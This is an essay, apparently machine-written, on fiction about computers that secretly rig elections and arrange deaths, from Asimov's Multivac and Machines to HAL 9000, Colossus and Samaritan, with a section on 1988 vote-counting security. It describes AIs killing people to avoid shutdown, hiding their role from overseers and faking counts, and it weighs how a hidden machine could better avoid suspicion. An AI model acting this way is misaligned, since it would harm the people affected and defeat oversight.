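# Stories of computers that secretly rig elections and arrange deaths, and their influence on beliefs about AI takeover

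## What are these stories, and how do they differ from stories of open machine war?

Fiction about machines that take power is older than the computer industry, and most of it depicts open conflict. In the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films, machines fight people who know they are at war. A smaller group of novels, short stories, films and television episodes tells covert takeover stories, in which a computer secretly gains power through a necessary job it already does for a government or company. It alters an election count or arranges the death of someone who stands in its way, and people take the result for politics or bad luck.

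In the debate about real artificial intelligence (AI), an *AI takeover* means one or more AI systems gaining decisive power over human affairs against people's wishes. *Loss of control* is broader and means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, whether or not a system seized power. E. M. Forster's novella "The Machine Stops" (1909) shows the difference. *Computers in Fiction* (Franklin, 2000) summarises it as the story of a global machine that makes all decisions and meets almost every physical need, until it breaks down and civilisation ends. People in the story have given up the means to live without the machine, though it never conquered them. A *trope* is a plot element or character type that recurs across many works, such as the computer that fixes an election or the killing that looks like an accident.

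### The four parts of the plot

A covert takeover story has four parts. First, institutions depend on a machine to count votes, keep records or advise officials, and could not easily do this work without it. Second, the machine has an aim that the people around it do not know about. Third, it pursues that aim through ordinary procedures, so each step looks like routine office output, such as a tally, a transfer order or a maintenance schedule. Fourth, it conceals its part, so chance or another person usually gets the blame.

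A story that lacks any one of these parts is a different kind of story. Altering a record gives a machine power only if people act on the record, and concealment works only while nobody has a reason to check. In *Gog*, a 1954 film, a huge computer runs a secret underground military base and turns on the people who built it, but the Science Fiction Filmsite explains that Russian saboteurs have altered its program. The hidden aim is human, so the film is a spy story in which the computer is a weapon. The aim is similarly human in two novels that the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers* groups together, D. G. Compton's *The Steel Crocodile* (1970) and John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which well-meaning political elites use computers to repress people. Without concealment, the story is about open machine government. The same entry lists several novels about revolts against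 a mechanical mind that rules more or less kindly, including Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) and Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970).

The hidden aim need not be cruel. Frederik Pohl's *Man Plus* (1976) presents a secret computer takeover as "not necessarily a bad thing", in the words of the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. This fits a little awkwardly with a definition of takeover based on people's wishes, since people cannot object to a ruler they do not know about. The sensible reading is probably that a ruler that has to hide does not have anyone's consent, however well things turn out.

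### Why one enormous machine

The machine in the early stories tends to be a *central computer*, a single machine on which a whole fictional government or society depends. This was a fair picture of the computers that writers could see at the time, though it may seem odd to readers used to laptops and phones.

Those computers were mainframes. The University of Auckland's *Computing History Displays* describe the mainframe as a large, heavy and expensive machine that typically filled a very large air-conditioned room. An institution often had just one. Users punched their work onto cards and handed them in at a computer centre, where expert operators ran the job and sent back a printout. This arrangement already had much of what the covert plot needed, because most people never entered the room the answers came from and few could have checked how the machine produced them.

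Economies of scale also favoured large, consolidated systems, according to the Computer History Museum's *The First Mainframes*. A companion page, *Mainframe Computers*, adds that the machines in turn made businesses more centralised. Governments relied on them too. NASA used the IBM 7094, a scientific computer of the early 1960s, to control its Mercury and Gemini space flights, and the US Air Force kept one in its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System until the 1980s. A novelist could therefore put a computer in charge of launching missiles by extending its existing role in missile warning.

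"Mainframe" is a convenient anachronism when applied to a story from 1955, and the writers would mostly not have used the word. *The origin and unexpected evolution of the word "mainframe"* (2025) traces it to the IBM 701 of 1952, which IBM built as separate units, called frames, so that each would fit through a standard doorway. The main frame was the unit that held the main part of the computer. The word started to mean a large computer only in the 1970s, because the industry by then also had small computers and needed a name for the large ones.

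In the 1950s, the American public's word for a computer was "UNIVAC", the name of the machine that CBS put on television for the 1952 presidential election. WRVO (2012) reports that, with just over three million votes counted, the machine gave odds of 100 to 1 that Dwight Eisenhower would win, and that somebody held the forecast back, most likely the programmers, who thought it ridiculous. Eisenhower won in a landslide. (According to the Computer History Museum's *UNIVAC Predicts an Eisenhower Win!*, the polls favoured his opponent, Adlai Stevenson, while WRVO says only that the race looked close.) The computer thus made its television debut by correctly predicting an election while people were still counting the votes. Isaac Asimov modelled the name of his fictional giant computer, Multivac, on UNIVAC, and first involved Multivac in an election in a 1955 story.

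Franklin argues that because real computers of the 1940s and 1950s were gigantic, fiction writers commonly imagined future ones as colossal, and sometimes had a single mechanical mind do all of a society's computing. Most of these writers did not foresee the microprocessor. John Wyndham's *The Outward Urge* (1959) still has programs on punched cards in 2044. In Kendell Foster Crossen's novel *Year of Consent*, a computer of 1990 fills ten floors of an office building and has 500,000 electronic tubes and 860,000 relays. C. W. Adams mocked this machine as "an intellectual dinosaur, all bulk and no brains" when he opened a conference on small computers in December 1954, according to a 2018 message on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group for the history of computing. The working memory Crossen described, excluding its extra banks, converts to roughly 50 kilobytes, less than some home computers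 had in the early 1980s.

One exception was Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), which put a networked computer with a screen and keyboard in every home. The hardware also cannot be the whole explanation, because the giant machine appeared in fiction before anyone had built an electronic one. Forster wrote about one in 1909, and Lionel Britton put an enormous mechanical brain on the stage in 1930, so UNIVAC and similar computers were real, named examples of an image that already existed.

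### Colossus, or taking power in the open

*Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones that Universal released as a film in 1970, has the same kind of central computer but almost none of the secrecy. Charles Forbin designs a machine to run the nuclear defences of the United States, and the President puts it permanently in charge, under the Rocky Mountains, where nobody can reach it. In the film's plot, as given in TCM's *The Forbin Project*, Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and requests a link to it. The two governments allow this, then worry about their secrets and cut the line. Colossus threatens retaliation, and by the time the governments give way, an American missile has destroyed a Russian town. Forbin and Guardian's designer, Kuprin, plan to destroy the computers. The computers find out and order Kuprin's execution, and later that of two technicians who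 helped try to overload the system. They also blow up missile sites in both countries as punishment, and Colossus tells the public, "Obey me and live or disobey me and die."

Only one of the four parts of the covert plot, dependence, is fully present in the story of Colossus. Colossus states its aim, uses threats, and kills people as punishments that it wants others to know about. The secrecy comes mainly from the human characters. Forbin pretends to have a love affair with a colleague so that they can talk unobserved, the two governments put out cover stories about the missile strikes, and their technicians secretly fit the warheads with dummy triggers. Colossus acts covertly only once, when it lets the disarming go on for a while before revealing, with two nuclear explosions, that it has been watching. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the computer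 as "emotionless, arrogant and practically omnipotent", and a machine that powerful has no reason to hide.

The two kinds of story require an audience to believe different things. A critical essay on the film *Colossus* argues that its warning loses its force because the plot works only if both superpowers have given a computer irrevocable control of their missiles, which the essay calls implausible. A covert story assumes much less at the start, since the machine needs only a dull job that somebody has to do, but the audience must later believe that nobody checks the results.

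They also differ in what could save the people in them. In *Colossus*, everyone knows who the enemy is, but it is so strong that resisting it takes force or sabotage. The machine in a covert story may be weak enough for a technician to switch off in a minute, but someone would first have to suspect it and audit what it has done.

### Half a plot, mostly

Many works contain only one half of the covert plot. They have the rigged vote or the arranged death, and the other half is missing. The clearest case with both is "Prophets", a 2014 episode of the American television series *Person of Interest*: Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Delivers One of the Most Disturbing Episodes Ever* describes the vote tampering, and The A.V. Club the danger to the life of a pollster. So anyone who speaks of "the" story in which a computer steals elections and murders its opponents is mostly joining up pieces of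 different works. The main ones are these:

- 1950: "The Evitable Conflict", short story by Isaac Asimov, about machines that manage the world.
- 1954: *Year of Consent*, novel by Kendell Foster Crossen, with the ten-storey computer SOCIAC.
- 1955: "Franchise", short story by Asimov, with Multivac and an election.
- 1958: "All the Troubles of the World", short story by Asimov, with Multivac again.
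- 1966: *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, novel by Robert A. Heinlein, with Mike, the central computer of a lunar colony.
- 1966: *Colossus*, novel by D. F. Jones, filmed in 1970, as the open contrast.
- 1968: *2001: A Space Odyssey*, film by Stanley Kubrick, with the spaceship computer HAL 9000.
- 1976: *Man Plus*, novel by Frederik Pohl, with a secret takeover.
- 2014: "Prophets", television episode, with both halves.

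A story's inclusion on this list doesn't show how many people read or saw it. Franklin credits the film of *Colossus* with bringing Jones's idea to a wide public, but the film, which had cost $2 million, took about $309,000 in the cinemas that the trade paper *Variety* tracked in 1970. Any wide audience must have come mostly later, through television and video.

### Picturing, expecting and wanting action

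Such a story might change what people can picture, what they think likely, or what they want done, and it can easily do one of these without the others. People who worry about this influence, and people who welcome it, often talk as if it were a single effect.

Stories can most easily lead people to picture an event. Someone who has watched "Prophets" can describe, step by step, how a computer might steal an election, and perhaps could not before. That person may still put the chance of it happening near zero, as most viewers of a vampire film do with vampires. Expecting an event is a belief about the world, which a researcher would have to measure separately, for instance by asking for a probability. People may see a clear prediction and still not expect the event. The UNIVAC programmers, for example, had the landslide forecast on paper, with odds, and apparently did not believe it.

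Two people who think a machine takeover is equally likely may still disagree about whether to act, because one of them thinks that nothing can stop it or that other problems are more urgent. A viewer frightened by a television story about a rigged election might want paper ballots, a ban on some kinds of AI research, or stricter rules for polling companies. These measures address different dangers, and paper ballots would not stop a machine like Colossus. A survey that finds people afraid of AI does not show which of these measures they want, or whether a story caused their fear.

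## How do fictional computers take control of elections?

The *Person of Interest* episode "Prophets" aired on CBS in October 2014, two weeks before the US midterm elections. The series is about two rival AI systems. Harold Finch, a reclusive programmer, built the Machine, which gives him and a small team the identity numbers of people in danger. Its rival, Samaritan, has replaced the Machine as the US government's intelligence system and works through a man called Greer and armed operatives.

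### The rigged election in "Prophets"

Simon Lee, whose number comes up this time, is the pollster for New York's governor, James Murray. Lee has called ten out of ten elections correctly, according to Not Just Another TV Site's *Person Of Interest*, and he expects Murray to win this one. Murray loses to Michelle Perez by the same margin by which the polls had him winning. His campaign manager berates Lee for most of the night, until the two men fight. It is understandable that the manager blames Lee's polling, since pollsters do get elections wrong and he has no reason to suspect a computer.

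According to Gizmodo, Lee goes back to his data and finds three oddities: thousands of votes seem to be missing, the exit polls do not match the count, and thousands of the campaign's reminder calls to voters got a busy signal. Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* treats the blocked calls as Samaritan's method, and calls it alarming that something so simple could rig an election. A reader disagreed in the comments, writing that hundreds of thousands of votes had simply disappeared.

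The exit polls suggest that the reader was right. Exit polls cover only people who have just voted, so a Murray supporter who never got a reminder and stayed at home is missing from both the exit polls and the count. Blocked calls could therefore have upset Lee's forecast, but they would not have made the exit polls disagree with the count. If the two disagree, either the exit polls were bad, which does happen, or somebody altered the count.

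The size of the swing supports the same conclusion. Suppose Murray should have won by 200,000 votes. To make him lose by 200,000, Samaritan would have to delete 400,000 of his votes or move 200,000 of them to Perez, since each moved vote takes one from him and gives one to her. Moving votes requires half as many changes and leaves turnout the same, so a careful cheat would probably prefer it. A good pollster might notice missing votes, and a result that exactly reverses the forecast margin is rather conspicuous for a machine trying to stay hidden.

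Samaritan controls the count, but Lee notices the rigging because he has an independent estimate of the result, based on asking voters. Finch's team assumes that Samaritan will kill him for it. When Lee turns up at Perez's press conference and Martine Rousseau, one of Samaritan's operatives, starts to move through the crowd, the team thinks she is about to murder him. Instead, Perez collapses and dies at the beginning of her speech, because Rousseau has slipped her two medicines that are fatal in combination.

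Rousseau then goes after Lee, who hides in a hotel. Finch disables the security cameras there and cuts off the phone and internet in Lee's room so that Samaritan cannot find him. Unaware that anyone is protecting him, Lee borrows a maid's mobile phone and dials 911. Finch ends the call, but Samaritan has already intercepted it. Rousseau and Root, a member of Finch's team, shoot at each other through a floor, and two other members knock Lee out and leave him in a dumpster behind his office.

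Samaritan has wanted Perez's running mate, Nick Dawson, as governor all along. Under New York's constitution, a lieutenant governor-elect becomes governor for the full term if the governor-elect dies, so killing Perez gives Dawson the job without another vote. Greer has already met Dawson and given him lines to speak. The plan requires both the fraud, to get the ticket elected, and the murder, to make Dawson governor.

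Finch and Root nearly helped Samaritan by forcing Perez out themselves. They had discovered that she was once arrested for prostitution under another name, and Finch planned to send her the details anonymously in the hope that she would resign. Dawson would presumably have succeeded her in that case too.

This is a roundabout way to install a governor. Samaritan may use it because reporters scrutinize candidates for governor much more closely than their running mates, though this is a guess. Greer reveals that Samaritan has put 58 candidates into office around the country, whom he describes as having "no guts or backbone". The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest* objects that the whole scheme relies on people, who are not very dependable. Samaritan seems to deal with this by choosing the weakest people it can find. That may not work, since a governor who obeys Greer might later obey somebody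 else.

The cover-up is the bleakest part of the plot. In the covert plot the machine has to conceal its part, and here its enemies complete the cover-up. Samaritan kills people who know about the rigged election, so Finch saves Lee by destroying all the evidence and lying to him so that he stops believing in it. Lee decides that he has had a sort of breakdown and confesses that there was no conspiracy. Doux Reviews observes that the team has to wreck Lee's career and self-worth to keep him alive.

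The writers still side against Samaritan. In flashbacks to 2001, Finch asks an early version of the Machine about a couple whose car has broken down in the desert, the wife with a broken leg. Their chance of survival is 31% if the husband carries her and 40% if he leaves her, so the prototype recommends leaving her. Finch deletes it because he thinks a system that does not care about people is liable to try to rule them. Samaritan is the kind of system he was afraid of building. The writers also have the villain, Greer, tell Rousseau that "Humanity must be carefully governed."

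### From UNIVAC to a single voter

In "Prophets" a good forecast exposes a false count. Isaac Asimov had earlier imagined a forecast so good that nobody bothers to count.

He had a real example to work from in UNIVAC's forecast of the 1952 presidential election. Max Woodbury, a mathematician at the University of Pennsylvania, had helped devise a method that compared early returns with how returns had come in at previous elections. The computer applied this method to only about one in twenty of the roughly 61 million votes cast, and predicted 438 electoral votes for Eisenhower and 93 for Stevenson. The final figures were 442 and 89.

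In Asimov's "Franchise" (1955), an old man called Matthew, who can remember ordinary elections, tells his granddaughter how they ended. As computers grew, they could work out the result from fewer and fewer votes, until the government built Multivac, which needs only one voter. In 2008 Multivac picks Matthew's son-in-law, Norman Muller, a store clerk from Bloomington, Indiana, who does not want the honour but cannot legally refuse it.

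Government agents guard Muller and take him to a room where technicians attach instruments to him. The instruments record how his body reacts as he answers questions on matters such as the price of eggs. He never names a candidate. A technician explains that Multivac already has nearly all the information it needs about the country but lacks a measure of how a human mind responds to it, which Muller supplies. Multivac then computes the winners of the national, state and local elections.

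Nearly all of the result must come from Multivac's own model of the electorate, because one person's opinion reveals almost nothing about a country. The margin of error in an ordinary poll shrinks with the square root of the number of people polled. It is about 3 percentage points for a random sample of 1,000 people and about 10 points for a sample of 100. For a sample of one, the same formula gives 98 points. Muller's role is to adjust the model's result slightly, or perhaps to let people keep calling the process an election.

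Multivac thus controls the outcome, lawfully and in public. As far as Asimov shows, it has no secret aim, unlike the machines in his earlier story "The Evitable Conflict," which steer people without telling them. Yet if Multivac made an error, or an operator introduced one on purpose, nobody could find out. Simon Lee could compare a count with a forecast, but in "Franchise" the forecast is the result, and there are no ballots for the defeated candidates to have recounted.

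Asimov shows his disapproval of this through irony rather than condemning it outright. Nobody in the story suffers, and the country seems to run well. Muller spends most of the story dreading that people will blame him for the result, but he finishes it full of patriotic pride that the citizens have exercised their free vote through him. Matthew grumbles, but nobody pays him much attention.

Asimov named his fictional computer Multivac because he misunderstood the name UNIVAC. It stood for Universal Automatic Computer, but he thought it meant a computer with one vacuum tube, and reasoned that a more powerful machine would have many.

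### Mike fixes an election for his friends

In *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, Robert Heinlein's novel about a revolt on the Moon in 2075, a computer called Mike rigs an election. The novel ran as a magazine serial from December 1965 and was published as a book in 1966. Mike is the colonial government's main computer and the best friend of the narrator, Mannie, a computer repairman who nicknamed him after Sherlock Holmes's brother Mycroft. Reactor's *A self-aware computer and a revolution on the moon* (2010) describes Mike as a computer that has become self-aware and is slowly becoming a person. Hardly anyone knows this except Mannie and his two fellow conspirators, a young activist named Wyoming Knott and Mannie's old teacher, known as Prof, whom Bernardo (2022), in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress by Robert A. Heinlein*, lists as a political philosopher and revolutionary.

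The conspirators decide to make Mike the chairman of their revolution. According to Shmoop's *The Moon is a Harsh Mistress Chapter 9 Summary*, Mike invents a human persona, Adam Selene, to be a chairman people will follow. At first Adam is little more than a name and a voice. As the movement grows and more members want to speak to him, Mike gives him a face, a body, an office and a secretary called Ursula, though Adam can appear only on television. Mike also manipulates the telephone system to keep the rebels' conversations confidential.

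Once the rebels have power, they have to hold an election. In a passage that Daily Kos quotes, Prof argues that every age has its own political myth. Kings once claimed that God had anointed them, so the practical problem was making sure God anointed the right man. Now the myth is the will of the people, and Prof thinks the problem has changed only on the surface. He and "Adam" give the candidates they favour a head start in collecting signatures, and Adam, who is officially above party politics, makes his sympathies known. People vote at banks, and a computer counts the votes.

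Human politicians have long used the tricks that come before the count. What Mike does to the totals is less clear, because Heinlein doesn't show it. Mannie and Prof are away on Earth at the time. When Mannie gets back, he finds that he has won a seat in the new Congress. He remembers that Mike once issued a pay cheque for an absurdly large sum as a joke, and he wonders how many people really voted for him. He thinks of getting the truth out of Mike, then realizes he hardly needs to, because Prof had fixed the result in advance and arranged to be on another world when it happened.

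The only evidence of the fraud is one character's inference, although Heinlein gives no reason to doubt it. He never reveals how many votes Mike invented or moved. Prof approves of the fraud, which was apparently his plan. Mannie approves afterward, or at least he stops worrying about the new Congress and keeps quiet. He decides not to ask Wyoming about it, because he thinks she doesn't need to know and will play her part better if she suspects nothing.

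Mannie also explains that nobody will catch them because people assume honest figures fed into a computer will come out honest. He believed this himself until he met a computer with a sense of humour. Mike counts the votes, and only friends who know what he is could suspect him.

Unlike Samaritan, Mike does not want to govern anyone. The human conspirators choose the aim and benefit from the result. They act in secret, as the machine does in a covert takeover story, but here the machine is their accomplice. Heinlein also seems to approve of what they do. He shows the colonial authorities as oppressors and the rebels as brave and funny, and nobody in the novel is punished for the false count.

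Mannie tells the story looking back, and its opening may cast doubt on what the revolution achieved. On the first page, he reads in the newspaper that the Luna City Council is about to license, inspect and tax food vendors. He had helped to overthrow one government and fix the election of the next, and now the Moon has ordinary politicians. Bernardo thinks the novel leaves readers wondering what the Moon's freedom will amount to in the long run. But the novel doesn't go so far as to condemn the fraud. Heinlein mostly objects to governments, including honestly elected ones.

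### Compulsory voting in the Hive

In Sharkey's *The Programmed People* (1963), voting is a religious duty. Ten million people live in the Hive, a sealed city in the Rocky Mountains that a computer called the Brain keeps running. They vote in temples, where a screen may light up with a proposition at any moment. The worshippers then queue at the voting boxes, insert a metal identity plate and press a button for or against. Anyone who misses more than three votes in a quarter of a year is supposedly sent to hospital for "Readjustment", but there is no hospital, and robots drop the patient into an incinerator.

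The rules make some missed votes almost unavoidable. A temple holds 5,000 people and has 375 boxes. The screen stays lit for five minutes and each voter may take 30 seconds, so ten people can use each box, for a total of 3,750. If everyone in a full temple took the full 30 seconds, 1,250 people would miss the vote. The hero, Lloyd Bodger, starts the story twelfth in a queue, with two missed votes already against him. He gets his plate into the slot only because a young woman lets him go ahead of her, and in his hurry he presses a button without looking.

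Lloyd votes no on a proposition to lower the draft age to fifteen "in the interests of good government". Citizens are supposed to know from such phrases which button to press, and Lloyd's father, the Hive's second-ranking official, has taught him all of them. The ballot is supposedly secret, but the Brain identifies him by the plate in the slot and orders his Readjustment. The President, Fredric Stanton, has the record erased as a favour to Lloyd's father.

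A vote against the government can thus be a death sentence even when the count is accurate. The Brain never falsifies a total in Sharkey's story. Stanton manipulates the voters before they vote. He speaks through robot preachers in every temple, frames the propositions, and can have people killed for the wrong answer. The Brain counts the votes and enforces the penalty. The automatically generated summary on the story's Project Gutenberg page mistakenly describes a government "known as the Brain".

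Sharkey's history of the Hive, which the Brain plants in Lloyd's mind, begins with a disputed presidential election in 1972. The loser asks for a recount. The winner, Lester Murdock, insists that the country must first install automatic voting machines, and the loser protests that this would be a new election, not a recount. Murdock gets the machines, and when Congress rejects his plan to build the city, he puts it to a direct vote of the people and wins. He then asks why a country that votes directly on everything needs representatives, which frightens Congress into accepting retirement on full pay. Another proposition takes the vote away from people who abstain too often. It passes by about 70% to 30%, and nobody seems to notice that it is unfair to the people who did not vote on it.

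The Brain once chooses a ruler by itself, though it does so by applying the US constitution literally, not out of ambition. A nuclear war kills everyone outside the Hive, leaving five million children and Lloyd's father, who by law may never hold the top office. The Brain calls a presidential election and then finds that nobody is eligible, because the constitution requires a president to be at least 35. It decides that the first of the children to reach that age will win by default, and it locks the control room for a quarter of a century until one does. Stanton becomes president on his 35th birthday, in November 2026, without a single vote.

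Stanton learns to exploit this. The Brain will not let him serve more than two four-year terms, so he has a "presidential year" redefined as five trips of the Earth around the Sun. The Brain sees nothing wrong with that, and his second term lasts twenty years. (Sharkey loses track of his own dates at this point, and has Stanton near the end of that term in June 2026, some months before he takes office. The story's other title, *Ultimatum in 2050 A.D.*, fits the arithmetic better.)

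Late in the story, Lloyd questions the Brain at a keyboard. It tells him that its purpose is to serve people until they know enough to run the Hive, and that it must also prevent them from learning how. When he asks why, it replies that the President has decreed it. The Brain doesn't fear its own end, and it was Stanton who ordered it to stay in power.

The citizens can see that they have to vote yes, but they don't know what Readjustment means, and they can't compare notes with people elsewhere because the rules keep them to their own districts. Before he joins the rebels, Lloyd asks how he could possibly check the war dead against the Brain's figures in a city of ten million. Sharkey gives the plainest verdict of any of these writers by having the Brain destroyed. Lloyd's father, whose body is full of radiation from an old cancer treatment, reaches critical mass in the control room, which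 kills him and Stanton as well.

### What people could check in 1988

While novelists were writing about computers that rig elections, American election officials were buying computers to count votes. *Counting Votes* (Dugger, 1988), a long article in *The New Yorker*, described how widely they were used on the day before that year's presidential election. Computer-based systems had spread from town to town since 1964 and were about to count 55% of the national vote, or about 52 million votes if 95 million people turned out. The share was 75% in the largest jurisdictions.

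Dugger's main worry was that almost nobody could see how the computers counted votes. Private companies wrote the *source code*, the original program that tells the machine how to count, and claimed the right to keep it secret, even from election officials. The president of the leading supplier stated in a legal document that an outsider who obtained the code could use it to compromise elections. Because the code was secret, most local officials certified results they could not verify. They were like Heinlein's voters, who trusted the figures because a computer had produced them.

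Tests of the vote-counting systems were weak. The usual public test of the most common system, which counted holes in punched cards, used 55 ballots. Dugger asked Robert Naegele, California's chief expert on certifying such systems, whether it would find a "time bomb", a hidden instruction to start moving votes from one candidate to another at a set time. "Of course not," said Naegele. Illinois instead ran many thousands of mock ballots through its local systems, and in its latest round found errors in the basic counting instructions in almost a fifth of the examinations. Officials could recount the holes in punched cards if they still had the cards, and a hand audit of ballots can expose a false total whatever the program does. Some newer machines kept no individual ballots, and in many places they erased the electronic record of each voter's choices as soon as they had counted it.

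Dugger also found someone a little like Simon Lee in Terry Elkins, who managed a losing campaign for mayor of Dallas in 1985. After studying the surviving records for months, Elkins came to believe that somebody had manipulated the computerised count to keep the candidate out of a runoff. The Texas attorney general investigated and told Dugger that he had not heard adequate explanations for the anomalies. The Dallas authorities considered the matter closed for lack of evidence of a crime. Elkins may have been right, or the candidate may simply have lost fairly. Nobody can tell which when the program is secret and the records are incomplete, and an honest winner can't show that the count was fair either.

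The independent experts Dugger interviewed agreed that no computer program could be completely secure against fraud. Some, including Naegele and Roy Saltman of the National Bureau of Standards, accepted that somebody could steal a local election by computer but thought stealing the presidency was practically impossible. They stressed that nobody had ever proved a case of tampering with a program, and blamed the known failures on poor administration and testing. Others, including Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI International, thought a thief could steal the presidency and could easily leave no trace. The lack of proven cases is weaker evidence against fraud if a competent thief leaves no trace, but it is still evidence, because some thieves would make mistakes and computers had been counting votes for more than twenty years by 1988.

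Both groups saw programmers, company insiders, hackers and dishonest election workers as the possible culprits, and neither suspected the computer of having goals of its own. The fears of 1988 were therefore closer to the stories of Stanton and Prof than to that of Samaritan.

In the article's best-documented case of harm, which involved no culprit, a federal judge found that the punched-card system in St. Louis had failed to count some voting positions on 4% to 8% of the ballots from black wards in four local elections since 1981, compared with about 2% in white wards. Michael Roberts, a black candidate, had lost one of the city's elections by a quarter of one per cent. The evidence indicated that the computer skipped places where voters had punched too many holes or none, and the judge ordered officials to count those ballots by hand. The city appealed.

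## How do they arrange deaths without being suspected?

A computer that counts votes can change the result by itself, but killing a person takes something physical, such as poison, a crash or a lack of air, and most of the machines in these stories have no hands. In "Prophets", Samaritan uses a human assassin. In other stories, the method depends mostly on what the machine already controls: an economy, a spaceship's air supply, a submarine's instruments, the telephone network or a weapons workshop.

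### Ruined careers instead of deaths

The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), get rid of their opponents in much the same way as the murderous computers do, but without killing anybody. Asimov explains the Machines' reasoning unusually carefully.

The story takes place in the 2050s, when four Machines run the world economy, one for each region. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed some small errors. World Steel has made too much steel, the Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are producing less than they should, and a food plant in Tientsin has laid off workers. Nobody can check the Machines for faults, because mathematicians used each calculating brain to design a more complicated one, and after ten such steps no human could follow the result. When Byerley's staff gave a Machine the steel figures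 and asked what had gone wrong, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

Byerley visits officials in the four regions. One mentions Rama Vrasayana, who ran a plant that extracted iodine from brine. The Machine let a competitor with a better process open in the same city without warning Vrasayana to modernise or merge. He lost the business and took a lesser job at the new plant. Another official remembers Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal until part of it caved in, though nobody died. When officials put his original data through the Machine again, the answer allowed for heavy rain, which his figures had not. Villafranca protested that the Machine had first given him a different answer, which he had followed faithfully. They offered him a subordinate post, and he quit.

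Both men belong to the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful people who dislike the Machines. So do five directors of World Steel and at least one man from the company selling the Almaden mines. Byerley decides that the members are deliberately disobeying the Machines to discredit them, and he wants to outlaw the Society.

Susan Calvin, an expert on the psychology of robots, tells him that disobedience can't explain the errors. Whenever an executive disobeys, his disobedience becomes data for the next problem, and the Machine can adjust its next answer to allow for it. If a manager always makes 10% more steel than the Machine orders, the Machine can get 1,100 tons by ordering 1,000. Calvin concludes that the Machines made the errors deliberately.

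Calvin thinks the Machines can do this without breaking the First Law of Robotics, which forbids Asimov's robots to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Because the Machines work for everyone at once, she thinks the law has become "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm." She reasons that economic disruption harms humanity more than anything else, and that the most likely cause of future disruption is the destruction of the Machines. They must therefore protect themselves for humanity's sake by dealing with the people who threaten them. A Machine may harm an individual only minimally, and only to save a greater number, so Vrasayana can still earn a living. It must also keep all this secret, because people would be unhappy to learn that they no longer run their own affairs, and that unhappiness would also be a harm.

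The limit is not very reassuring, because minimal harm presumably means the least harm that works. Taking away Villafranca's post was enough because the post was what made him dangerous. If an opponent stayed dangerous without one, the same reasoning seems to allow something worse. In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, which borrows from this story, the computer V.I.K.I. does cause greater harm, sending robots to take control by force and accepting that some people will die.

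The Machines need very little access. They give advice, and people follow it because it is usually good. Each loss has an ordinary explanation, such as a stronger competitor or a careless engineer. In the East, waste has risen from about a thousandth of one per cent of production to something under a tenth of one per cent, which could be nearly a hundredfold. The official there blames the growing complexity of the yeast industry, and he may be partly right, since the industry is twenty times its old size. Byerley sees the pattern only when he puts the cases from all four regions together and finds the same society behind them.

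Calvin might be wrong. She admits she is guessing, and she counts the Machine's refusal to explain itself as evidence for her guess, so it is hard to see what answer from a Machine would count against it. Byerley's theory fits most of the same facts. The best evidence for hers is Villafranca's claim that the Machine's answer had changed, which the official who heard it took for an excuse. Asimov fairly clearly wants readers to believe her, though he leaves them to decide whether the news is good. Byerley calls it horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, because humanity was always subject to economic forces and the weather, and the Machines at least understand them.

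### HAL and the air supply

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has much more direct power over far fewer people. It runs Discovery One, a spaceship on its way to Jupiter with two astronauts awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, and three in hibernation. HAL controls the doors, the life support and the small pods the crew use to work outside.

HAL reports that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail. Bowman fetches the part, and tests find nothing wrong with it. HAL attributes the discrepancy to human error and recommends putting the part back and waiting for it to fail. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, where HAL can't hear them, to discuss disconnecting HAL, but it reads their lips through the window. When Poole goes out with the part, HAL kills him with a pod. Bowman asks what happened, and HAL says it doesn't have enough information.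 While Bowman is out in another pod recovering Poole's body, HAL cuts off the life support of the three sleeping astronauts. It then refuses to let Bowman back in.

The fault report matters as much as the air supply, because without it Poole would have had no reason to be outside. The film does not settle whether HAL invented the fault or made an honest mistake and then killed to avoid being disconnected. (AI researchers have since tested language models in simulated situations where a model that faces replacement could let somebody die.) Arthur C. Clarke's novel, released alongside the film, gives a clearer motive. HAL is supposed to pass on information accurately, but it also has orders to hide the mission's true purpose from Bowman and Poole. If they were dead, it would no longer have to lie to them. In the novel, HAL's superiors on Earth order it disconnected, and HAL fakes the antenna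 failure to interrupt their message. It kills the sleeping crew members by letting the ship's air into space.

HAL is bad at avoiding suspicion. Mission Control has an identical computer on Earth, which disagrees about the antenna part. HAL would have done better to predict the failure of something nobody could fetch and test. Once Poole is dead, only Bowman and HAL are awake, and Bowman knows he didn't do it. He gets back into the ship through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's modules until it stops working. If Bowman had also died, Mission Control would have had five dead astronauts and probably only HAL's account of how they died, and an accident in deep space would have been plausible.

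In Clarke and Kubrick's earliest draft, the computer is a robot called Socrates. To demonstrate it to a visiting senator, its designer asks it to turn off the oxygen to two hibernating men. Socrates refuses and cites Asimov's First Law. HAL never mentions such a law, and apparently has none.

### The Entity's phantom enemy

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL has to kill the astronaut Frank Poole itself. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), an AI called the Entity instead tricks a submarine's crew into destroying themselves.

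The submarine, the Sevastopol, is a new Russian vessel that is supposed to be undetectable. Its instruments show an attack by an enemy submarine that doesn't exist, so the captain fires a torpedo. The torpedo turns round and sinks the Sevastopol in the Bering Sea, killing everyone aboard.

This plot is easier to believe than most because submariners can't look out of a window. They know about the water around them only through instruments, and if an attack were real, a crew that waited for independent proof would die. The Entity needs to control the instruments and presumably the torpedo's guidance, but its plan works even if everyone aboard is competent and loyal. Anyone who studied the launch records afterwards would find that the captain had followed his training, and might well blame the crew, a faulty torpedo or a foreign navy. Only the crew see the enemy disappear, which reveals the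 trick, and they die moments later.

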